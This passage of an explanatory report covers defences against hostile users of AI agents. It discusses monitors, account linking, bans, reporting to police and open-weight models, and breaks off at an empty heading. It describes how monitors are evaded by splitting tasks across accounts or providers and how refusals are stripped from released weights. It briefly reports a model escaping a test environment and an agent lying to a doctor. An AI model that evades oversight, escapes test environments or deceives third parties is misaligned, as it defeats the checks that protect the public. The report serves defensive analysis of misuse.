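Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed tasks from 22 per cent to 4 per cent, which is good evidence that context helps. The monitor that read single messages still caught most of the harmful tasks, so some individual steps must have looked suspicious, unlike those in the eight-step example.

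The timing figures look worse than they are, because almost all the badly timed flags were early, often at a preparatory step. An early flag still stops the harm if the user is hostile, and the 10 per cent limit already accounts for interruptions to harmless tasks. But the provider may have little evidence to show a reviewer at that point. The figures are somewhat optimistic, however, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed it in advance, the timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

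A false positive rate of 10 per cent is far too high for blocking users automatically. If 100 out of a million tasks were hostile, the best monitor would catch about 96 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 others. The monitors in the benchmark could still serve as the first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's.

Most of the monitors also flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because no harm followed. A provider looking for hostile users might disagree, since asking an agent to steal passwords is evidence of hostile intent even if the agent refuses. The right response is then to review the account, because there is no action to block.

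All these results come from artificial conversations in which a single model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote the agents' messages and made up the output of their tools. Nobody tried to deceive the monitors, and the researchers say that a good score is not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary.

OpenAI monitors its own models in research and internal work in several stages, and it expanded this system after incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first screening usually relies on probes of a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewing model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts and reconstructs the events. In a September incident with no hostile user, the system raised an alert within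 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes this system's first screening for further review. This would be particularly useful against hostile customers, because the provider would otherwise have no direct way to count the tasks its first screening missed. If reviewers found three hostile tasks in the sample, the provider could estimate that about 60 had passed the first screening (3 ÷ 0.05). The estimate would leave out any hostile tasks that the reviewers also failed to recognise.

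### Memory across conversations

A monitor that reads each conversation separately can miss a harmful task if the user starts a new conversation for each step. Brown and colleagues therefore compared detectors that score each request on its own with detectors that also use the user's earlier requests. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

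Llama Guard 3, a ready-made classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, but split questions were still harder to detect than jailbreaks.

The simplest memory keeps a user's most recent requests. This works if many of them are harmful, but a user can push the revealing ones out by sending enough harmless requests in between. The researchers instead kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history, however old they were, and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge must be good enough to work out what the requests have in common.

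This memory also made flags much more reliable when harmful requests were rare. The researchers set the detectors to catch 90 per cent of the harmful cases, then added harmless requests. The share of correct flags fell from 16 per cent to almost nothing for the detector that judged requests singly, but stayed between 13 and 19 per cent for the detector with memory. Because more than four in five of its flags were still wrong, a provider could reasonably use such a detector to choose which accounts its staff should review, but not to ban users automatically.

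Such a memory could help against Boko Haram's specialist units, which send many fighters' questions through a few accounts. The question about getting motorcycles over a trench looks more suspicious if the same account asked about captured weapons the week before. Nobody has published a test of whether a monitor would link the two questions.

### Limits on tools and confirmation

A provider can also restrict what an agent can do. OpenAI trains its most capable models in isolated environments with limited privileges and no live internet access. An agent that customers use for real work needs more freedom, but a provider that runs the agent's browser or computer can still block some tools and websites or limit how fast the agent acts. A speed limit would have slowed GTG-1002, which relied on several operations per second, but it would also slow programmers who run many agents at once.

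These restrictions work less well when the user supplies the tools. GTG-1002's operators connected Claude to hacking software on systems they had set up themselves. Anthropic could refuse to produce the next command or cut off the operators' access to Claude, but it could not take the software away.

Many agents ask for confirmation before they do something irreversible, such as deleting files or sending money. This protects users from an agent's mistakes and from instructions that a stranger has planted in an email. It does not protect other people from a hostile user, who can simply approve the harmful action. GTG-1002's operators, for example, reviewed Claude's findings and approved each break-in.

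Requiring confirmation can stop a hostile user only if someone other than the user must give it. A provider could require proof that a network's owner has agreed to a test before letting its agent attack the network, much as Anthropic does for the top tier of its verification programme. A bank or pharmacy can also make its own checks before completing an agent's order. These third parties can be fooled too, as the title of *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* shows.

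### Splitting work across accounts and providers

Keeping a record of a user's requests helps only if the provider knows that the requests come from the same user. Suppose the hostile user in the eight-step example opens four accounts and takes two steps with each. The odds of hostility for each account are then 9 in 10,000, far below the 10 per cent threshold, even if the monitor keeps each account's full history.

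Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their detector depends on a stable identity. They argue that new accounts take time to set up and require different payment or identity details, and that switching between accounts may look unusual. They also cite the GTG-1002 case as evidence that banning accounts can disrupt such a campaign. If the provider can link the four accounts, it can put all eight steps back into one sequence.

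Linking accounts doesn't help when a user divides the work between companies, because none of them has the whole sequence. Anthropic says it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude, so the group might have used other models without Anthropic knowing.

Dividing an agent's work in this way takes some effort, because later steps often depend on earlier results, such as a password or a network map, which the attacker has to pass from one model to the next. GTG-1002's software already did this between separate copies of Claude, and sending some tasks to another company's model would probably not have been much harder. The extra work could be a real obstacle for a group with less technical skill.

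Companies can warn one another about hostile users, and Anthropic says it notified industry partners about GTG-1002. But a company usually has to notice something suspicious before it can warn others. If the user divides the task so that each provider receives only ordinary requests, no provider has a reason to send a warning. Providers also have no record of any step the user runs on an open-weight model on his own computer.

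## Monitoring accounts, banning users and warning the police

Misuse monitoring means reviewing usage across conversations and accounts to find hostile users and act against them. Even a hostile user who words every request innocently leaves a record of which subjects he returned to, when he asked about them and which accounts he used. Investigators can spend days comparing conversations, whereas a classifier that blocks requests has to decide within seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring among the company's main protections, alongside model alignment, sandboxing and blocking.

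### From the first signal to a ban

The process usually starts with software. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which checks a file's digital fingerprint against those of known harmful files. These tools work best on kinds of misuse that somebody has already described.

A provider can find other kinds of misuse by grouping similar conversations. Anthropic described an early system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. An analyst might see that 5,000 conversations concern school timetables and 40 concern drone motors, without reading any of them. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, though no single conversation had broken the rules. Grouping works well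 for finding networks that repeat themselves, but it may miss a lone attacker whose unusual plan doesn't resemble anyone else's.

Trained staff then read what the software flagged. An OpenAI reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. Reviewers work on secure systems that limit access to users' information. Banned users can appeal. A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, where staff use structured criteria to assess the risk of real violence and may consult mental health and behavioural experts.

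OpenAI has also announced milder measures. On 30 October 2026 it said that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might temporarily pause the account if this happened repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Since July it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A mistaken pause harms an innocent user much less than a mistaken ban, so OpenAI can reasonably pause an account on weaker evidence. But a pause also alerts a hostile user that he has attracted attention, perhaps before the company knows enough to ban him.

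### Why most flags are wrong

Hostile users are so rare that even an excellent detector mostly flags innocent people. If one in a million of a service's 1.2 billion weekly users is hostile, the service has 1,200 hostile users. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 1,190 hostile users and 1.2 million innocent ones each week, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take 2,500 people working 40 hours a week.

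A second check of the same quality would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It would confirm 99 per cent of the correct flags and only 0.1 per cent of the false ones, leaving about 1,180 hostile users and 1,200 innocent ones, so about half the remaining flags would be right.

In practice, checks tend to make the same mistakes because they usually use the same text. If a novelist asks how her character would plan a massacre, a classifier may flag her, and so may a second classifier and then a hurried reviewer. If the second check clears only 90 per cent of the innocent users flagged by the first, instead of 99.9 per cent, about 120,000 innocent users remain flagged and only about one flag in 100 is correct. A second check is therefore more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the account's earlier conversations, its links to other accounts or information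 from outside the company.

The provider could also raise the detector's threshold. If the detector then caught only half the hostile users but wrongly flagged one innocent user in 100,000, it would produce about 600 correct flags and 12,000 false ones. Reviewers could read them all, and roughly one in 21 would be right. But the provider would miss 600 hostile users instead of 12, which may be acceptable for petty fraud but is much harder to accept for mass murder.

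### What a ban costs an attacker

Even a correct flag achieves little if the user can open another account. Suppose each attempt to get forbidden help has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of leading to a ban. Neither happens in 79.2 per cent of attempts (0.99 × 0.8), and the user tries again. The other 20.8 per cent end in success or a ban, so each account has about a 4.8 per cent chance (0.01 ÷ 0.208) of succeeding before it is banned. An attacker who can keep opening accounts needs about 21 on average.

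He makes about 100 attempts across those 21 accounts, as many as he would need if the provider never banned anyone. The bans only force him to open 20 more accounts. Doubling the chance of a ban to 40 per cent raises the average to about 41 accounts, but he still succeeds eventually if he keeps going. For someone who can open a free account in two minutes, that is fairly little extra work.

The provider does much better if it can recognise him when he returns. The table uses the original 20 per cent ban rate and assumes that he keeps trying until he succeeds or the provider shuts him out permanently.

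| Chance that each ban shuts him out permanently | Chance that he ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 4.8% |

Even a one in ten chance of recognising him therefore protects the service far better than doubling the ban rate. The table is based on the assumption that he can't move to another platform, but Boko Haram's units switched platforms as well as accounts.

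Linking accounts also gives investigators more evidence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has been actively banning users if they’re suspected of malicious activities* quotes OpenAI as saying that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour had revealed links between apparently unrelated activity on different platforms.

Some signals that link accounts are unreliable. Students at one university may share an internet address, so a provider that bans everyone at a hostile user's address will ban bystanders too. The virtual private networks that trainers gave ISWAP's fighters disguise a user's address. Payment details are harder to change than an address, and a verified identity is harder still.

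Resellers make linking harder, because one company's account may carry requests from thousands of people. The provider can't stop a hostile user by banning the account without cutting off everyone else who uses it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026, intermediaries that let other people use OpenAI's models directly have needed OpenAI's review and approval. Apps that only build a model into their own features don't need this approval, so OpenAI may still depend on their developers to tell it which customer sent a request.

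### What companies publish about the users they ban

AI companies describe some of their investigations in threat reports. Claims Journal (2026) summarises cases that OpenAI published in February. In one, people used a cluster of accounts to run a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month. Users of other accounts wrote emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, and asked for guidance on face-swapping software. An invitation to a consultation is ordinary business correspondence, so investigators needed the accounts' other activity to interpret it.

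Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI later banned accounts connected to a Russian operation that had a "think tank" in Latin America as a front, and to an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under false bylines.

Such reports, like Anthropic's on GTG-1002, are good evidence that a company can find some organised misuse but poor evidence of how much it misses, because it can only write about what it found. They also tend to feature operations that leave public traces, such as fake news articles, so they may miss private requests for operational help, as early studies of militants' forums did.

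Investigators may not know what happened after a conversation. OpenAI's report on abuse linked to China describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to monitor the travel of "Uyghur-related" people by comparing transport bookings with police records. OpenAI banned the user but couldn't confirm whether anybody had built the system.

Terrorist use has often come to light instead through suspects' chat logs, which increasingly appear in court filings, according to an expert quoted by DW. After a trial, a company could make the case much more informative by publishing whether its systems had flagged the suspect before the arrest and what its staff did next.

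### Tumbler Ridge

In one case much of that information is already public. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the shooter's account. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police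 were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

Lawyers for some of the victims describe the decision differently. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. If so, some of the staff who had seen the conversations thought at the time that the danger was serious enough to report.

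OpenAI's requirement that the danger be imminent was badly suited to this kind of case. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it may well not have been imminent in June 2025, even if the user already intended it. People can spend months planning violence, and a company that waits until the danger is imminent loses much of the time it gained by detecting it early.

The ban also didn't stop her from using a second account. O'Leary says OpenAI discovered that account only after her name became public, although it already had a system for finding banned users who return. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province argues that OpenAI had the user's name, email address and internet addresses for both accounts. If both accounts had the same name, a simple comparison might have linked them, but across the whole service it would also produce many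 false matches because people share names and internet addresses.

OpenAI says it had already changed its referral criteria in the months before the letter. The criteria now allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. Since OpenAI still describes the test as "imminent and credible" risk, it must be interpreting "imminent" more loosely than before. It also promised the Canadian government a direct contact for the police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its detection thresholds.

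OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims*.

We can't tell from a single terrible outcome where the threshold should have been. We would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed in 2025 and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. Reporting every such account would have been an easy decision if there were only ten, but with 50,000, police would have had little chance of picking out the one that mattered.

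### The lawsuits

Families and victims filed seven cases against OpenAI in April 2026, and teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The September complaints allege that OpenAI's leaders vetoed a recommendation to tell the police and cared more about the company's reputation than about the danger. They also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision.

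British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It also objects to OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour, which it says told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". Tom's Hardware counts 37 other US lawsuits over the shooting.

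The chat logs would settle some of these disputes, because they would show whether the user described a plan or only violent fantasies. OpenAI has given the logs to the RCMP. But British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company has refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

### Should companies have to tell the police?

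Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States already allowed the company to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require it to do so. A legal duty to report would remove some of that discretion.

One argument for a duty to report users to the police is that once a company closes an account, it can no longer see what the person is planning, and nobody else knows there is anything to look for. A ban without a report may therefore protect the public less than either a report or continued monitoring would. Police can also do things that a company can't, such as speak to the family or check whether the person has a gun.

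A duty would also make the decision depend less on commercial interests. Reporting a customer to the police may bring bad publicity, while staying silent usually does the company no harm unless an attack follows. The plaintiffs' allegations about OpenAI's motives remain unproven, but any company has this incentive to stay silent.

The main drawback is false reports. In the earlier example, two checks with related mistakes left about 100 innocent users flagged for every hostile one. If a law required the provider to report every flagged user, police would receive about 120,000 reports a week and would soon stop taking most of them seriously. Officers might also arrive at the home of a novelist or a frightened teenager. According to Edelson, OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

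Badly designed penalties would make this worse. If a company risks a large fine for every attacker it misses, and nothing for a false report, it will report every doubtful case to the police.

A duty to report users to the police could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone with violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor, and the chatbot might persuade him to see one. But he may say nothing if he expects a visit from the police. The reports would also go to whichever government has authority over the user. A company that had to report "extremism" everywhere could help a government persecute its critics or a minority, such as the one whose travel OpenAI's banned user wanted to monitor.

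US law already requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover. That duty is easier to apply than a duty to report possible violence would be, because the material itself is illegal, whereas most talk about violence is lawful and someone has to judge what the speaker intends.

These objections are strong against a duty to report every warning sign but much weaker against a narrower duty. A law could require a report when trained reviewers conclude that a user probably intends serious violence against other people, even if the attack seems months away. It could protect companies that reach the opposite conclusion in good faith, and limit reports to the conversations that police need. Whether such a law would have applied in June 2025 depends on what OpenAI's reviewers concluded, which the two sides dispute.

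OpenAI's recent figures are weak evidence that more reporting is practical. The company says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 15 a week across all the countries it serves, which police can probably handle. But Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI didn't break the total down by place or outcome, or give an earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell how many referrals were justified or whether the new criteria led to more of them.

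### Sharing intelligence about terrorists

Police can act on one dangerous person, but a militant group that uses several companies' chatbots is a problem for all of those companies too. Most of the large AI developers, or their parent companies, belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist use of their services. GIFCT (2025) describes sessions in which members' safety teams compared threats and practices and discussed new ways to share information.

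Its best-known tool is a database of hashes, which act as fingerprints for files. When one company identifies a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash so that other members can find copies without exchanging the video itself. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) points out that this tool deals with content rather than the misuse of models. A conversation about attacking a checkpoint, for example, may contain no file to match. Synthetic media can also evade the tool, since a group can generate a new version of a video instead of copying the old one.

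Heath proposes that companies and governments send reports of terrorist misuse to a shared centre, perhaps within GIFCT. Analysts there would check the reports and share what they learned, including jailbreak patterns and other signs of misuse. Some industries already have similar centres for sharing information about cyberattacks. The centre could help counter the switching between providers that former Boko Haram members described, because a method discovered by one provider would soon stop working on the others.

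Companies using a shared centre would need to be much quicker to share jailbreaks than people's names. Sharing a jailbreak that turns out to be harmless wastes a little of other companies' time, but a person wrongly named as a terrorist may lose access to every major chatbot without knowing why. Each company should therefore review a named person's activity on its own service before banning them.

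Governments and outside researchers can supply information that no provider has. Their tips help by raising the share of hostile users among the accounts under review. Suppose a tip directs the provider to 1,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to hostile users. The detector from the earlier example would flag about 10 hostile users and one innocent one. Roughly 10 in 11 flags would then be right, compared with one in 1,000 across the whole service.

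Providers could get some useful tips from public or semi-public channels. Moonshot researchers studying extremists on Telegram saw them sharing links to their chatbot conversations, according to DW. If a researcher passed such a link to the provider, the provider might be able to find the account. Islamic State's magazine *Voice of Khorasan* has also published guidance on using AI, from which providers can learn something about what its readers may try.

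*When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues for formal structures for governments and AI developers to share what they know. It cites two American research centres that support giving developers more information, in one case including national security intelligence. But intelligence agencies protect their sources, and a company can't easily check a secret tip. A government could also abuse the arrangement to get a company to watch its political opponents. A company can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by treating a tip as a reason to investigate and banning users only on evidence from its own service.

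Developers' own priorities are another obstacle. Heath found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate risk area in the frameworks that set out their most serious risks, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of weapons of mass destruction. A bill in the US Congress would require annual assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI for six years, but would not oblige developers to test for or prevent such use.

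### The missing detection rates

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of hostile users they catch. The number of bans doesn't measure this, because it rises both when detection improves and when misuse increases. OpenAI's October announcement did not give the number of bans for violence. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months.

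OpenAI has published some figures for another detector, its new classifier for child sexual abuse images. In early tests, it flagged 48 per cent fewer images, presumably compared with existing tools, and found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Each flag was therefore nearly twice as likely to be right (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). These figures don't show how many abusive images the tools missed, but they let an outsider judge how much reviewing time the new classifier saves.

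A company could publish similar figures for violence without helping attackers much. It knows what share of flags its reviewers uphold, how long reviews take and how many bans it reverses on appeal. It can also count the banned users it finds on new accounts, though that count leaves out any it doesn't detect.

Measuring how much a detector misses is harder. OpenAI reviews a random sample of its own agents' activity to do this, but hostile customers are too rare for a sample of ordinary size to work. In the example with 1.2 billion users, a detector that catches 99 per cent of the hostile ones leaves 12 unflagged. A random sample of a million unflagged users would contain none of them about 99 per cent of the time. If the detector caught only half, the sample would still contain none about 61 per cent of the time, so an empty sample would do little to show which detector was in use.

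Planted accounts would work better. Authorised testers could open, say, 200 accounts and use them for a month as a militant unit might, without telling the monitoring staff which accounts were theirs. If the company banned 120, it would have caught 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The test would also show how many harmful answers each account got before it was banned, and how often finding one account led investigators to others run by the same tester.

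## Open-weight models and the removal of safeguards

When a hostile user runs a model on his own computer, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the published files, and the user can change those files.

### Why refusals can be removed

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place and adds a tendency not to share some of it. A hostile user of a hosted model can only try to overcome that tendency by changing the prompt, but a user who has the weights can change the model itself.

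One way to remove a model's safeguards is to train it further. The developer taught the model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and somebody else can adjust them again so that it complies. This takes far less work than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and only its tendency to refuse has to change. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported cutting the refusal rate of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters to about 1 per cent for less than $200.

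People also remove refusals by editing the weights directly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusals in 13 open-weight models depended largely on one simple pattern of internal activity. Someone with a model's files can edit the weights so that the model can't produce this pattern. It then rarely refuses, even if nobody has trained it on a harmful answer. Anthropic's probes also rely on the fact that simple patterns in a model's activity carry meaning, which a provider can use to detect misuse. A model that has lost its refusals through training or editing is called a stripped or "abliterated" model.

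Removing a model's safeguards can make it perform worse, because the parts that produce refusals may also have other functions. The damage varies. Removal gets harder as models get larger, though Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) reported experiments on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But disguising a question to get past a hosted model's safeguards can also make the answer worse, and users of a model without safeguards don't need to disguise their questions.

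Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. When the US government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could shut off access for everyone, but Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, cannot do this with copies on other people's computers. Hostile users also don't all need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, since one person can remove them and upload the modified model for everyone else.

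### How stripped models behave

Tech Against Terrorism reported that the two models with safeguards removed in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If each model answered about 90 questions, the true refusal rate of the model that always complied could still be up to about 3 per cent.

According to a summary published with Davies's talk on jailbreaks, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. Davies didn't give that figure in the talk, saying only that AISI had seen much less progress where attackers can alter the weights, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even if the figure is right, it applies only to the first person to break a model. At that ratio, a safeguard that holds for seven hours on a hosted model would hold for 28 minutes on an open-weight one, but once someone puts a copy without the safeguard online,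 the next user only has to download it.

Some open-weight models have such weak safeguards that a hostile user hardly needs to remove them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but these refusals did not persist.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Between the two releases, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US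 models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable at hacking.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, so a company with a competent security team would be a harder target. In a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models gained it on an average of 20 flaws.

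Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison exaggerates how much more useful those models would be to a hostile user. If he can't get past a better model's classifiers, a weaker model that reaches step 17 without refusing is more useful to him.

Moonshot went ahead with the release a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. In August the security company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped one of AISI's test environments. No hostile user was involved, but the company's chief executive said in The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* that the missing guardrails made it "a very good hacking model".

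The bigger change came with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October and published in early November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity tests. The model refused none of the questions on safety grounds, so there were no refusals to remove on that subject.

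The wide gap that the two institutes measured in July is already a poor guide to the current one. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces scores of 74.7 for K3.1 Pro, 83 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, the browser test on which the institutes gave Kimi K3 32 per cent. The test conditions may have differed from the institutes'. On another test in the same table, K3.1 Pro scored only about half as much as Astra.

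Attackers already use open-weight models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) cites researchers at CrowdStrike, who said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. As with militants' use of chatbots, nobody knows how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

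Removing a model's refusals doesn't give a hostile user access to knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after using automated filters to remove text about biological threats from the training data. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (roughly 2,500 books) of text about biological threats. The protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier methods applied after the initial training. An attacker who already has that much text on the subject probably has less need of the model.

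The researchers confirmed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in the conversation, such as search results, so filtering protects best against a novice who doesn't know what to look for. Their models were small, so the results may not carry over to one with 400 times as many parameters.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training went on, though nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks. The published model solved 81 per cent of the exploit tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with both included.

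The evidence for filtering's apparent modest success is weaker than the percentages suggest. Moonshot's published scores on this test, for its own models and two competitors, are 33.3, 57.1, 81.0, 85.7 and 90.5 per cent. These match 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 correct answers out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The rise from 7 to 17 between Kimi K3 and its successor is much too large to be chance. On these figures we can be fairly sure that the model became far better at hacking, but not that filtering held it back at all.

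Two things probably explain why Moonshot's result was so much weaker than O'Brien's. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Second, dangerous biology includes many experimental facts that a model can't easily work out for itself, whereas a model that understands a program well enough to repair it has most of what it needs to attack it. Moonshot concluded that better programming data had raised the model's hacking ability. Filtering should therefore work better when the danger lies in specific facts than when it lies in a general skill.

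By that reasoning, filtering training data could help keep recipes for explosives out of a model, although they overlap with chemistry and mining texts. It could do almost nothing to stop a model from answering Boko Haram's questions about tactics and supplies, because a model that knew nothing about vehicles, radios or terrain would be useless.

### Making weights harder to alter

Developers can also try to train a model so that later tampering fails. In tamper-resistant training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker's further training and adjust the weights so that it achieves little. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and reported that it withstood many of the attacks they tried. Qi and colleagues later found that modest changes to an attack could defeat such defences.

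Attackers have an advantage once a model's weights are released. The developer must anticipate how people will tamper with the model before release and can't change their copies afterwards. An attacker can try one method after another on his own machine, measuring each result, without risking a ban. A safeguard that takes an extra week to remove may still deter an impulsive attacker, unless someone more patient has already uploaded a copy without it.

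### Testing the stripped version first

Hostile users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its developer should find out what the model can do without them before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did less well than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

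Moonshot is not publicly known to have released a test of this kind for either Kimi model. Its narrower stated aim is to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of what any AI model can do in hacking, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than proprietary models that have been public for at least three months.

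The concern is reasonable, but proprietary models are a doubtful basis for comparison because they are protected by classifiers, verification and account monitoring. Even if it doesn't advance what AI can do, publishing a model of nearly the same ability lets unverified users do more without being monitored. A better comparison would be with the help a hostile user can already get from other open-weight models or extract from hosted ones. By that standard, K3.1 Pro may still have added little, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher on Moonshot's own test.

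A test of a model with its safeguards removed can also go out of date. Kimi K3's score on the exploit test more than doubled in three months, mainly because Moonshot trained it further. Anyone with the published weights could in principle have done the same training, though few hostile users outside governments have the computers or the expertise. A developer deciding in July whether to release the weights would have needed a wide safety margin to allow for how capable further training could make the model by October.

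### Duties on companies that host the models

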